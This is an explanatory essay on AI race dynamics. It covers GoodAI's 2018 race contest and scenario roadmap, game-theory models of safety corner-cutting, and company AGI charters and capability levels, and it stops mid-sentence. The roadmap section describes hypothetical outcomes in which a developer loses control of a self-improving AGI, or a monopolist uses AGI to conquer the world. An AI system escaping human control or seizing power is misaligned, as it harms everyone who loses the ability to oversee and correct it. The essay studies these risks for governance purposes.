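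GoodAI originally planned to judge the second round, which was about the race, in two stages. An expert jury would reward the idea that showed the most promise for safe development, preferably a strategy people could act on. Industry leaders would then evaluate the top 10 entries, and perhaps a few others of their choice, and award a separate prize for "business acceptance". This was a good design because a proposal to restrain companies is of little use if no company would accept it.

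The round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 under the title "Solving the AI Race". By then the concerns were that developers might neglect safety and that only a few people might benefit. The round drew 59 entries, and 194 registrations from 41 countries.

GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* describes a single judging panel and no business stage. The judges gave each entry up to three points each for impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty. "Acceptance" meant how likely the actors involved were to accept the idea. A judge's guess about this is weaker evidence than an endorsement from someone who runs an AI company.

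Three entries won $3,000 each:

- Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer working on brain-inspired AGI, wrote about mitigating the problems associated with a race.
- Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified global solutions to the problem of AI safety.
- Ehrik Aldana used game theory to work out when two countries would cooperate on AI.

Three runners-up won $2,000 each:

- David Klimek, a business consultant, proposed a framework for managing the risks of emerging AI and AGI.
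- Gordon Worley proposed that AGI developers regulate themselves through an industry body.
- Morris Stuttard, a screenwriter, and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers.

Two of these entries dealt directly with the incentives that the workshops had found difficult. Worley's *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* (2018) proposes using the industry body to change what developers gain and lose, so that they benefit more from safety than from haste.

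Aldana's *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) describes four games that the United States and China might be playing, depending on the benefits and harms each expects from AI. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both countries prefer cooperating to racing, but each would do best by cheating while the other kept its word. In Deadlock, both prefer an all-out race to mutual cooperation. Participants in GoodAI's workshops had put much of their hope in building trust. Trust might help in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the countries can also detect cheating, but it doesn't help in Deadlock unless the payoffs change.

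The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. Rosa (2018) said in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that the next round would probably focus on measurable targets and on testing how robust the solutions were. GoodAI lists results for only the first two rounds, which together paid out $22,000, less than half a percent of the $5 million fund.

Five of the winners attended a conference in Prague that August and discussed their ideas with people from the chip company NVIDIA, the United Nations and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Yampolskiy, one of the judges, also invited them to submit papers to a special issue of a journal on coordination and superintelligence.

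### The imaginary company C1

GoodAI published a fuller version of its graph in September 2018. The graph follows C1 through three scenarios, some of them deliberately extreme to provoke discussion (GoodAI, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*, 2018).

The first begins with C1 creating AGI while its rivals are still racing. C1 grows anxious, deploys the system before making sure it is safe, and loses control of it. If the AGI then improves itself too fast for the developers to catch up, humans no longer control the future. The result could be a catastrophe, or a form of coexistence in which some people merge with the AGI and benefit from it while others do not. If the AGI improves more slowly, there may be time to regain control. The disruption could push the affected groups to form a safety consortium with C1, which might eventually rebuild the AGI safely and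 transparently.

The second scenario is a race in which developers take safety seriously but keep most of their research private, and their alliances are little more than public relations. In one of its two outcomes, a few companies start by working together on minor safety issues, and their collaboration grows into an international organisation for developing AGI jointly. GoodAI called it "United AI", by analogy with the United Nations. Its members would share work on algorithms and safety, and GoodAI thought this was the more likely way to reach a powerful and safe AGI.

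If the developers work in secret instead, the outcome depends on how many of them end up with AGI. If several get it at about the same time, for instance because of a leak, they could fight a "war of AGIs" for absolute control or settle into a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. If C1 keeps a monopoly, it could conquer the world, share the wealth, or keep the wealth and leave society very unequal. C1 could also lose interest in the world and leave Earth unnoticed to explore the universe.

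In the third scenario, narrow AI turns into AGI gradually. Companies and regulators form a consortium on narrow AI safety, where future AGI developers learn to trust each other. A company that works only on AGI might not join. Automation spreads slowly enough for governments to introduce something like a universal basic income. Once AGI arrives, the outcome again depends on what its creator wants.

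GoodAI concluded that collaboration was one of the keys to avoiding the worst outcomes, ideally through a safety consortium or a stronger body like United AI. A consortium forms in each scenario, but in the first only after C1 has lost control.

The graph is more useful as a list of possibilities than as a guide to action. It gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the catastrophe deserves more attention than the departure for space. In the first scenario, the outcome depends mostly on how fast an AGI can improve itself, which may be a technical fact that nobody chooses. Several endings depend on C1's motives, and GoodAI did not suggest how to influence them.

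Most of the graph also assumes that being first is a decisive advantage. So far, leads in AI have been short, and the cluster of major releases in late 2025 looks more like GoodAI's branch with several AGIs than like a monopoly. This is only limited evidence against the assumption, because GoodAI had in mind a system that rapidly improves itself. Even if the assumption is wrong, companies that believe it may still race.

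The roadmap's biggest gap is the lack of strong incentives to cooperate, and GoodAI admitted that finding the right ones at each point in time was "one of the biggest challenges". To join United AI, a leading company would have to share the work that put it ahead, and the roadmap gives it little reason to do so. RAND later modelled the choice of whether to accelerate AGI development, and its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration until there are coordination mechanisms based on common knowledge of the global risks.

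### The Foresight Institute's meeting on great powers

The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that works on emerging technologies, held an annual strategy meeting on AGI. In a survey at the 2017 meeting, 72 percent of respondents voted to spend the next one on coordination, especially among the great powers. About 50 people took part in 2018, including staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. One of them was Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic.

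The meeting produced a white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues). It cites a survey by Seth Baum, who found 45 projects in 2017 that were trying to build AGI. Many shared staff or worked together, which suggested that the field was still fairly cooperative.

Duettmann and colleagues compared a future AGI race with the nuclear and space races and expected AGI to be harder to manage for three reasons. It promises large profits, so more actors will want it. Its development costs were falling, which might let small groups compete. Its development is also hard to monitor, whereas satellites can spot a rocket site or a large nuclear plant. The second reason is less convincing now because the most advanced models require enormous investment. This also weakens the third reason, since a very large data centre is much easier to find than a small research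 group.

The white paper's recommendations cover a wide range:

- **Early cooperation.** Actors should begin with concrete issues where the stakes are low, and create common frameworks, curricula and benchmarks. Experts and decision-makers who trust each other should form a lasting community that can coordinate quickly in a crisis.
- **Governments.** They should work more closely with industry and universities, prevent malicious use by non-state groups, and let foreign machine-learning graduates stay longer.
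- **Military rivalry.** Individual experts from rival countries should meet privately, away from the media. Films could help to make cooperation more popular, as *WarGames* had influenced American thinking about nuclear war.
- **Companies.** They should signal cooperation through public statements and joint research. OpenAI and DeepMind had already published work together on training AI with human feedback.
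- **Safety research.** Senior researchers should break it into concrete problems that junior colleagues can solve, and present it as a matter of security.
- **Computer security.** Developers should move to operating systems with mathematically proven security, such as one called seL4, and governments should disclose the software flaws they find.
- **Cryptocurrency.** Safety groups should seek support from wealthy people in that community who have similar goals.

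Duettmann and colleagues also wanted more research on whether countries could compete over the security and predictability of their AI instead of its capabilities.

Much of this resembles the advice from Prague, especially the idea of starting with low stakes. In the white paper, Duettmann and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that idea, pointing out that people usually follow social norms when little is at stake, but that nobody knows whether they would when the stakes are very high and there is no chance to learn from mistakes. Cooperation on small things may build trust, but it is weak evidence of how a company would behave if it thought it was a few months from AGI.

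Another limitation was that the guest list for this meeting on great powers included no one from the American or Chinese government or from a Chinese AI company. Duettmann and colleagues acknowledged that their generally Western backgrounds limited the report.

### What became of the institute

The Foresight white paper is also the clearest evidence of the institute's influence. It recommends roadmaps and prizes for understanding AI races, links to GoodAI's graph and reproduces one of its diagrams of actors and their incentives. It calls the contest a valuable contribution, though not a complete solution. The praise is not independent, because Afanasjeva, who directed the contest, and Yampolskiy, who helped judge it, were among the white paper's authors.

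No AI developer seems to have said it changed its plans because of the roadmap or a winning entry. Staff from several leading companies heard about the work at Foresight's meeting, and it may have influenced some of them without leaving a record. The roadmap probably did little to speed up the race either, because it contained no dates or technical targets that a competitor could try to beat.

The institute faded quickly. GoodAI's *Proposals* lists three publications, two of them about the race, but not the constantly updated summary of everyone's roadmaps. GoodAI went back to its own research, publishing a new design for AI that keeps learning in December 2019 and pledging $300,000 in August 2020 for related outside projects. GoodAI's *About* now mentions the institute and the General AI Challenge as past work. The company's more recent projects include long-term memory for language models,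 a video game with AI characters, and swarms of intelligent drones.

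## Game models of the race and what they say about publishing plans

A mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI led to the warning at GoodAI's Prague workshop that some kinds of cooperation could make AI less safe. The model matters for roadmaps because a company that publishes one tells its rivals how much progress it has made and when it expects to build AGI. In the model, this knowledge often makes disaster more likely. Economists have since built models in which it can make disaster less likely, mainly because the competitors can respond to each other during the race.

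### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.75 has a 25% chance of causing one. The losers' safety levels do not affect that chance.

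A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. This rarely changes the winner if capabilities range up to 10, but usually decides the race if they range only up to 0.1. Skill therefore matters much more than cutting corners when µ, the top of the capability range, is high.

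Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They find it under three conditions:

- **No information.** Teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. A small cut in safety makes a team more likely to win, but also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*), or at 1 if that is lower.
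- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Weaker teams take more risks, because they would seldom win otherwise.
- **Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability. The strongest team wins, with a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it.

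Suppose two teams are racing, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 1.2. With no information, both choose total safety, and A wins without risk. With private information, A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% chance of disaster.

With public information, A can't keep its safety level at 0.75, because B could win by setting its own just below 0.45. B would rather have a 45% chance of success than let A win. A therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, which gives it a score of 1.2. B could match that only by dropping every precaution, which would gain it nothing, so A wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

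The danger comes from the closeness of the race. If A had 1.8 and B had 0.6, public information would show A that it could afford total safety, whereas with private information it would accept a 10% risk. Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might give the teams, the formulas produce these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
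| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race is always at least as safe when teams know nothing about their capabilities as when they know something. The researchers call this "the curse of too much information". In 2013, they could argue that AI teams were effectively this ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. AI companies can now test their own models, so ignorance is no longer a realistic option, and they have to choose between keeping the results private and publishing them.

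Publishing can be the safer choice, as the third row shows. When enmity is low and cutting corners makes a big difference, every weak team with private information takes large risks, while public information lets a team with a clear lead take fewer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in such cases and to guard it when enmity or µ is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

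In this model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a complete merger, in which a United Nations agency would develop the world's only AGI, following the example of the International Space Station. They also note that partners in a joint project might mislead each other to get more of the benefits. Armstrong and colleagues leave out such deception by assuming that whatever teams know about each other is true.

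The model also treats precautions only as a handicap. In a LessWrong discussion listed under *ai arms race*, a reader objected that developers may need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. This is plausible for everyday reliability, since customers avoid products that fail, but it is less reassuring about a flaw that appears only once a system is very powerful.

### Short races and long ones

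In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes one choice, and the length of the race is not a factor. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds. Safe developers pay for precautions in every round. Unsafe developers skip them and work *k* times as fast, but have a probability *p* of a setback in which they lose everything they have earned. Developers share a small benefit from their products in each round, and the first to finish the race wins a much larger prize. Inspectors may catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing for that round.

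A third type, the conditional developer, starts by acting safely and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. The population contains all three types, and developers tend to imitate those who are doing better. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, shows which behaviour spreads without assuming that anyone calculates an equilibrium.

The outcome depends heavily on the length of the race. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the benefit from intermediate products at 4 per round. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so payoffs depend almost entirely on speed. Over a million rounds, it is worth only 0.01 per round, and the intermediate products matter more. With a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe developers take over the population in a short race, while safe and conditionally safe developers take over in a long one.

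In a short race, two safe developers can each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones finish *k* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. The developers are therefore better off if everyone is safe whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*k*. However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*k*). If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, which gives three zones:

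- Above 78%, developers are safe because the risk frightens them, and regulation changes little.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Regulation helps here.
- Below 33%, they do better on average by being unsafe, so regulation that slows them down does harm.

Conditional developers don't change these thresholds. In a short race, by the time they copy a rival that cuts corners, the rival is already ahead. Adding teams makes things worse because an unsafe team is more likely to win. The middle zone then grows upwards until the zone where fear is enough disappears.

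The dilemma reverses in a long race. Safe behaviour can spread even where a little more risk would increase the average payoff, so Han and colleagues recommend lighter monitoring in those conditions. A later review of this work, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that unconditional sanctions can also reduce welfare in some short races by suppressing beneficial innovation.

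The case against regulation depends heavily on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff among developers. They also tried sharing the damage among everyone in the race, which left the short-race thresholds unchanged and still excluded people outside the race. By this measure, faster development can be worth a 30% risk of disaster. That may be reasonable when the disaster is a failed product. If the disaster could kill people who never chose to take part, the zone where regulation does harm would be much smaller.

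### Trust between rivals

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if all their competitors did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why firms with this preference might still race until disaster.

In one model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

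If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends. At some point the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm can stop at that point without falling behind, because its rival will see this and stop too. If the rival takes time to find out, the first firm to stop falls behind while it waits, and the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together remains one too.

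Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust. Each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and its trust is the odds that the rival is rational. They assume that the danger is already high enough for a rational firm to stop if its rival does. The result depends on the level of trust:

- With low trust, both firms race in every equilibrium until disaster strikes. Each thinks it too likely that the other would ignore its decision to stop.
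- With intermediate trust, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never stop.
- With high trust, stopping first can be worthwhile. The probability that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If the odds are twice the threshold, this is at most 25%, and if they are ten times the threshold, 1%.

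"High" trust can still mean a low probability that the rival is rational. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, if time is measured in years, firms discount future profits at 10% a year and a continuing race leads to disaster after one year on average. If news of a stop takes an average of two years to arrive, intermediate trust starts at about a 9% chance that the rival is rational, and high trust at about 17%. Disaster is so close that even a small chance that the rival will respond is worth taking. Nobody has estimated these numbers for real AI companies.

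Faster news of a stop helps a firm that is willing to stop first, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it can ruin a plan to stop together, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the temptation grows as the wait for proof gets shorter. Suppose that each firm gives its rival an 8% chance of being rational. If the average delay in the news is more than about 28 months, the firms can still stop together. Between about 28 and seven months, neither ever stops. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. If each firm gives its rival less than about a 5% chance of being rational, they race to disaster even with instant news.

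Drawing on the paper, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that slowing down would require companies to share information about their development, and tools to verify both that information and any slowdown. He compares this to nuclear arms control. His conclusion is reasonable, but a modest improvement in monitoring could leave distrustful firms worse off. Verification would need to be fast, or to give firms better reasons to trust each other as well as faster information about each other.

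The results also depend on the assumptions that stopping is permanent and that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if existing systems stay dangerous, a high but steady risk won't stop the race, because firms bear it whether or not they continue.

### Hidden progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same economists, drops both assumptions and lets firms slow down, pause and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the best AI is ahead of it. "Pacing" means keeping capabilities level with safety research, which carries no risk of disaster. When the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, two firms with equal capabilities can't sustain pacing forever. When the danger is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria. When it is high, pacing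 is still an equilibrium, but unrestrained racing is not.

They then suppose that a firm can see its rival's models only after deployment. If safety advances at half of a firm's top speed and deployment takes six months, a firm that breaks an understanding to pace can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. When the danger is intermediate, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to reveal progress before deployment. If the danger is low, pacing won't last even if progress is revealed early.

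The apparent contradiction with the curse of too much information arises because firms in the two models can use what they learn differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once, so the leader can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down when a rival slows down and race when it speeds up. This second model is more realistic for most of the race, because AI companies release new systems every few months and can change their plans. The first may fit the end better, if a company believes that its next system will give it a lead nobody can overturn.

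A credible plan to share the benefits of AGI could do more for safety than a detailed account of the dangers, because the size of the prize may matter more than information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two causes of excessive speed: the contest to win, and each competitor's neglect of the harm it imposes on the others. In its worked example, the probability of catastrophe is 12% if only the contest is removed, and 33% if the contest continues but each competitor takes the full shared harm into account. This supports the Tokyo workshop's idea that coming second should be acceptable.

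### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argue that describing AI development as a race carries risks beyond those of an actual race. The description can encourage developers to neglect safety and governance, and it can make conflict more likely. They accept that the language partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. They also look for descriptions that would encourage collaboration instead.

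In these models, talk of a race could be self-fulfilling when racing and restraint are both equilibria, because each firm's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. If firms keep hearing that their rivals are racing, racing becomes the sensible choice. Such talk would matter much less if the danger were very low or very high.

Even efforts to prevent a race can add to such talk. When Han and colleagues wrote that a race had begun, they cited, among other sources, the AI Roadmap Institute's report on its Tokyo workshop about avoiding one.

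Some people also benefit from describing AI development as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen made the argument in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. This shows that the language is useful to companies that want less regulation, but not how much it sped up anyone's work.

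The opposing argument is that a government may take a competitor's silence as a sign that the competitor is hiding a large project, and speed up its own. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped without the news getting through. Perry World House and RAND also considered whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be more dangerous than the race.

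Both arguments can be right, because they concern different statements. Saying "We must win" leads a rival to expect a race, while saying "We have stopped training this model, and these inspectors can confirm it" reduces uncertainty and gives the rival a reason to slow down. It is possible to make the second kind of statement without making the first.

### Publishing a position, a date or a safety standard

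Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a company reason to be careful about publishing its position in the race. When several companies are close together and badly want to beat each other, precise information about who is ahead pushes the leader to cut corners. Sharing this information is safer when the lead is large or enmity is low. But a company may exaggerate its lead to discourage rivals, so its claims about its own position are weak evidence.

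Han and colleagues' conditional developers can also react too late in a short race, even though they see exactly what their rival did. The useful information for Fudenberg and Koh's firms is whether a rival is keeping to an understanding, which an outside evaluator could confirm without publishing a detailed ranking.

None of the models includes a published date, but Han and colleagues' results suggest that publishing a near one is risky. If it convinces developers that a long race is short, those who were behaving safely can switch to unsafe behaviour even though the technology hasn't changed. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is one such date. The same information is useful to regulators, who have to know whether the race is long or short before choosing the rules. A developer could give governments its detailed forecasts in confidence, although rivals might then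 suspect that it was hiding something.

Publishing a date for stopping has a very different effect from publishing a date for reaching AGI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms at intermediate levels of trust can stop together only if they expect to stop at the same time, and a published date could create that expectation. A stopping date has no equivalent in Armstrong and colleagues' model because its teams choose only once.

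A safety standard works best when it binds every team. Suppose Team A, with a capability of 1.5, promises total safety regardless of what Team B does. Team B, with a capability of 1.2, can now win with a safety level just below 0.7. The risk of disaster falls from 70% to slightly over 30%, but A would lose the race, so it has little reason to make the promise. If both teams must keep their safety levels above 0.7, B can no longer overtake A by lowering its own, and A can win with total safety and no risk of disaster.

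In Han and colleagues' model, a common standard for a short race is most useful in the middle zone, which grows as more developers join. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that a standard can also build trust, but only if a reckless firm would find it hard to fake compliance. A reckless firm gives up almost nothing by making a public promise, which is why plans for a slowdown such as Plan A include verification.

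## Company charters and levels of AGI, 2018 to 2026

AI companies began writing their own roadmaps in the late 2010s. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop racing if a careful rival was close to building AGI first, a commitment that would be valuable according to the race models. Later documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide the path to AGI into levels, so that people can discuss how far a system has progressed without agreeing on what counts as AGI.

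### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI was a young non-profit when it published the Charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the final stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

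If the leading project believed this promise, it could use more of its lead for testing, because it would have one less competitor. But the trigger is hard to apply because it depends on forecasting someone else's work, much of it secret. Suppose a rival announces that it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. It may be exaggerating to make OpenAI give up. Even honest forecasters with the same evidence could put the chance at 30% or 70%, and they would also need to agree on what counts as success. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the rival was careful enough to deserve its help.

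The promise also applies only if the other project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. In a tight race, where the danger is often greatest, each company could reasonably think it was ahead. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would have too little influence.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles without the promise to step aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is arguably more realistic, since companies may find it easier to slow down together than to step aside alone. But it has no trigger, and Altman did not explain why he left out the old one. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed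 its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth about $800 billion, so stepping aside would have cost OpenAI's investors far more than in 2018.

### Planning for AGI and beyond

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes a strategy but gives no dates or capability thresholds. The strategy is mainly to release a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people can adapt gradually and OpenAI can learn from mistakes while the stakes are low. OpenAI said it would become more cautious as its systems approached AGI and would act as if the risks were existential. It also said it would significantly change its plans if releasing models began to do more harm than good, for example by speeding up an unsafe race.

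OpenAI planned to use AI in safety research, first to help people evaluate the output of more complex models and later to suggest new ways of aligning AI with human intentions. It wanted safety to progress faster relative to capabilities.

OpenAI also proposed that developers across the field submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and said that at some point they might need outside review before starting training. It wanted the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models. It also said that governments should have insight into very large training runs, and that public standards should set out when to stop one. OpenAI expected that it would be important for developers to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures".

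These are sensible proposals, but OpenAI did not say how anyone would recognise a critical juncture, or what it would do if other developers refused to join. Its support for audits has also come into question. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed in September 2026 to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. A company can favour audits and still object to a particular bill, but audits do little to reassure rivals if any company can skip them.

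OpenAI also defined AGI differently here, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet this definition without being able to do most paid work, for instance if it reasoned very well but could not operate the software office jobs require.

### Google DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) tried to make such definitions easier to compare. They reviewed nine and concluded that a good definition should focus on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it or whether anyone has deployed it. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life and should include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but physical tasks are optional.

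The framework has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
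| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, for spelling and grammar | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, for chess | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, for predicting protein structures | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Evaluators would rate a general system by comparing it with skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks and finding the highest level it reaches on most of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they classified it as Emerging AGI.

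"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale from ability. AI can serve as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, or an agent that acts alone. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but developers and users can still choose less, which is useful for safety. For example, a hospital could use a system with Expert-level ability as a consultant, only when a doctor asks for advice. Each role brings its own risks, such as too much trust in a consultant, or misaligned goals and concentrated power with agents.

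Morris and colleagues did not provide a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, for assigning systems to levels. They also declined to say what share of the tasks a system must pass, although they expected it to be very high but probably below 100%.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, OpenAI told its staff about a scale of its own. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the five stages, which Bloomberg had first reported:

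1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI's leaders placed the company at the first stage and close to the second. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, writes that a Reasoner was supposed to solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools.

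DeepMind's levels measure how well a system does its work, whereas OpenAI's stages describe what kind of work it does. An assistant that books the wrong flight half the time is still an agent on OpenAI's scale. It would get a low performance rating on DeepMind's scale because of its mistakes, and its freedom to book flights would be classified separately, under autonomy.

The order of OpenAI's levels is also questionable. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Astra could operate desktop software and had helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Astra was therefore doing some of the work of an Innovator while its reliability as an Agent was still uncertain.

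Goldman points out that AGI is not on the list. It might arrive at the fourth stage, the fifth or a later one. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* objects that the upper stages describe superintelligence, although OpenAI reportedly presented the scale as one for human-level AI. The objection is fair for the fifth stage, since no individual can do all the work of a large organisation.

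The point at which a system counts as AGI also had commercial consequences. Goldman explains that OpenAI's board would determine when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences covered only the technology before that point. In *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Fletcher and Vu Khan describe leaked documents that required $100 billion in profits before OpenAI could declare AGI, and a provision for independent experts to verify the declaration. They argue that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness. Profit is also a poor measure of ability, because a company could earn it from many narrow products, or build a general system and lose money.

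### A profile of ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind returned to the missing benchmark with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

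They propose testing in three steps:

1. Evaluators give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. They keep the tasks private so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party audits both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the US.
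3. For each faculty, evaluators calculate what percentage of these people the AI outperforms. The result is a profile of ten scores, with a measure of uncertainty for each.

A system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while one below the median in any faculty would likely struggle in some.

This baseline differs from the one in DeepMind's own levels. Suppose a model writes better code than 95% of adults who finished high school but only 30% of programmers. It would score very well against the general sample but fall short of Competent at programming under DeepMind's levels. Two laboratories could therefore both cite DeepMind and still disagree about the same result.

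The framework also needs tests that do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them. Tools also complicate testing, because a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. The researchers recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but the same model can then appear more intelligent with better software around it, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

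The profile also leaves out how a system tends to behave, such as how willing it is to take risks, which Burnell and colleagues say needs separate tests. A perfect profile would show that a system can do what people can do, but would give little evidence about whether it is safe to let the system do those things.

### From AGI to superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) go beyond AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They use "AGI" for DeepMind's Competent level, roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. They require much more of ASI than outperforming any individual. For example, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a problem with 2010 technology, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time.

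They describe four pathways, which could operate together:

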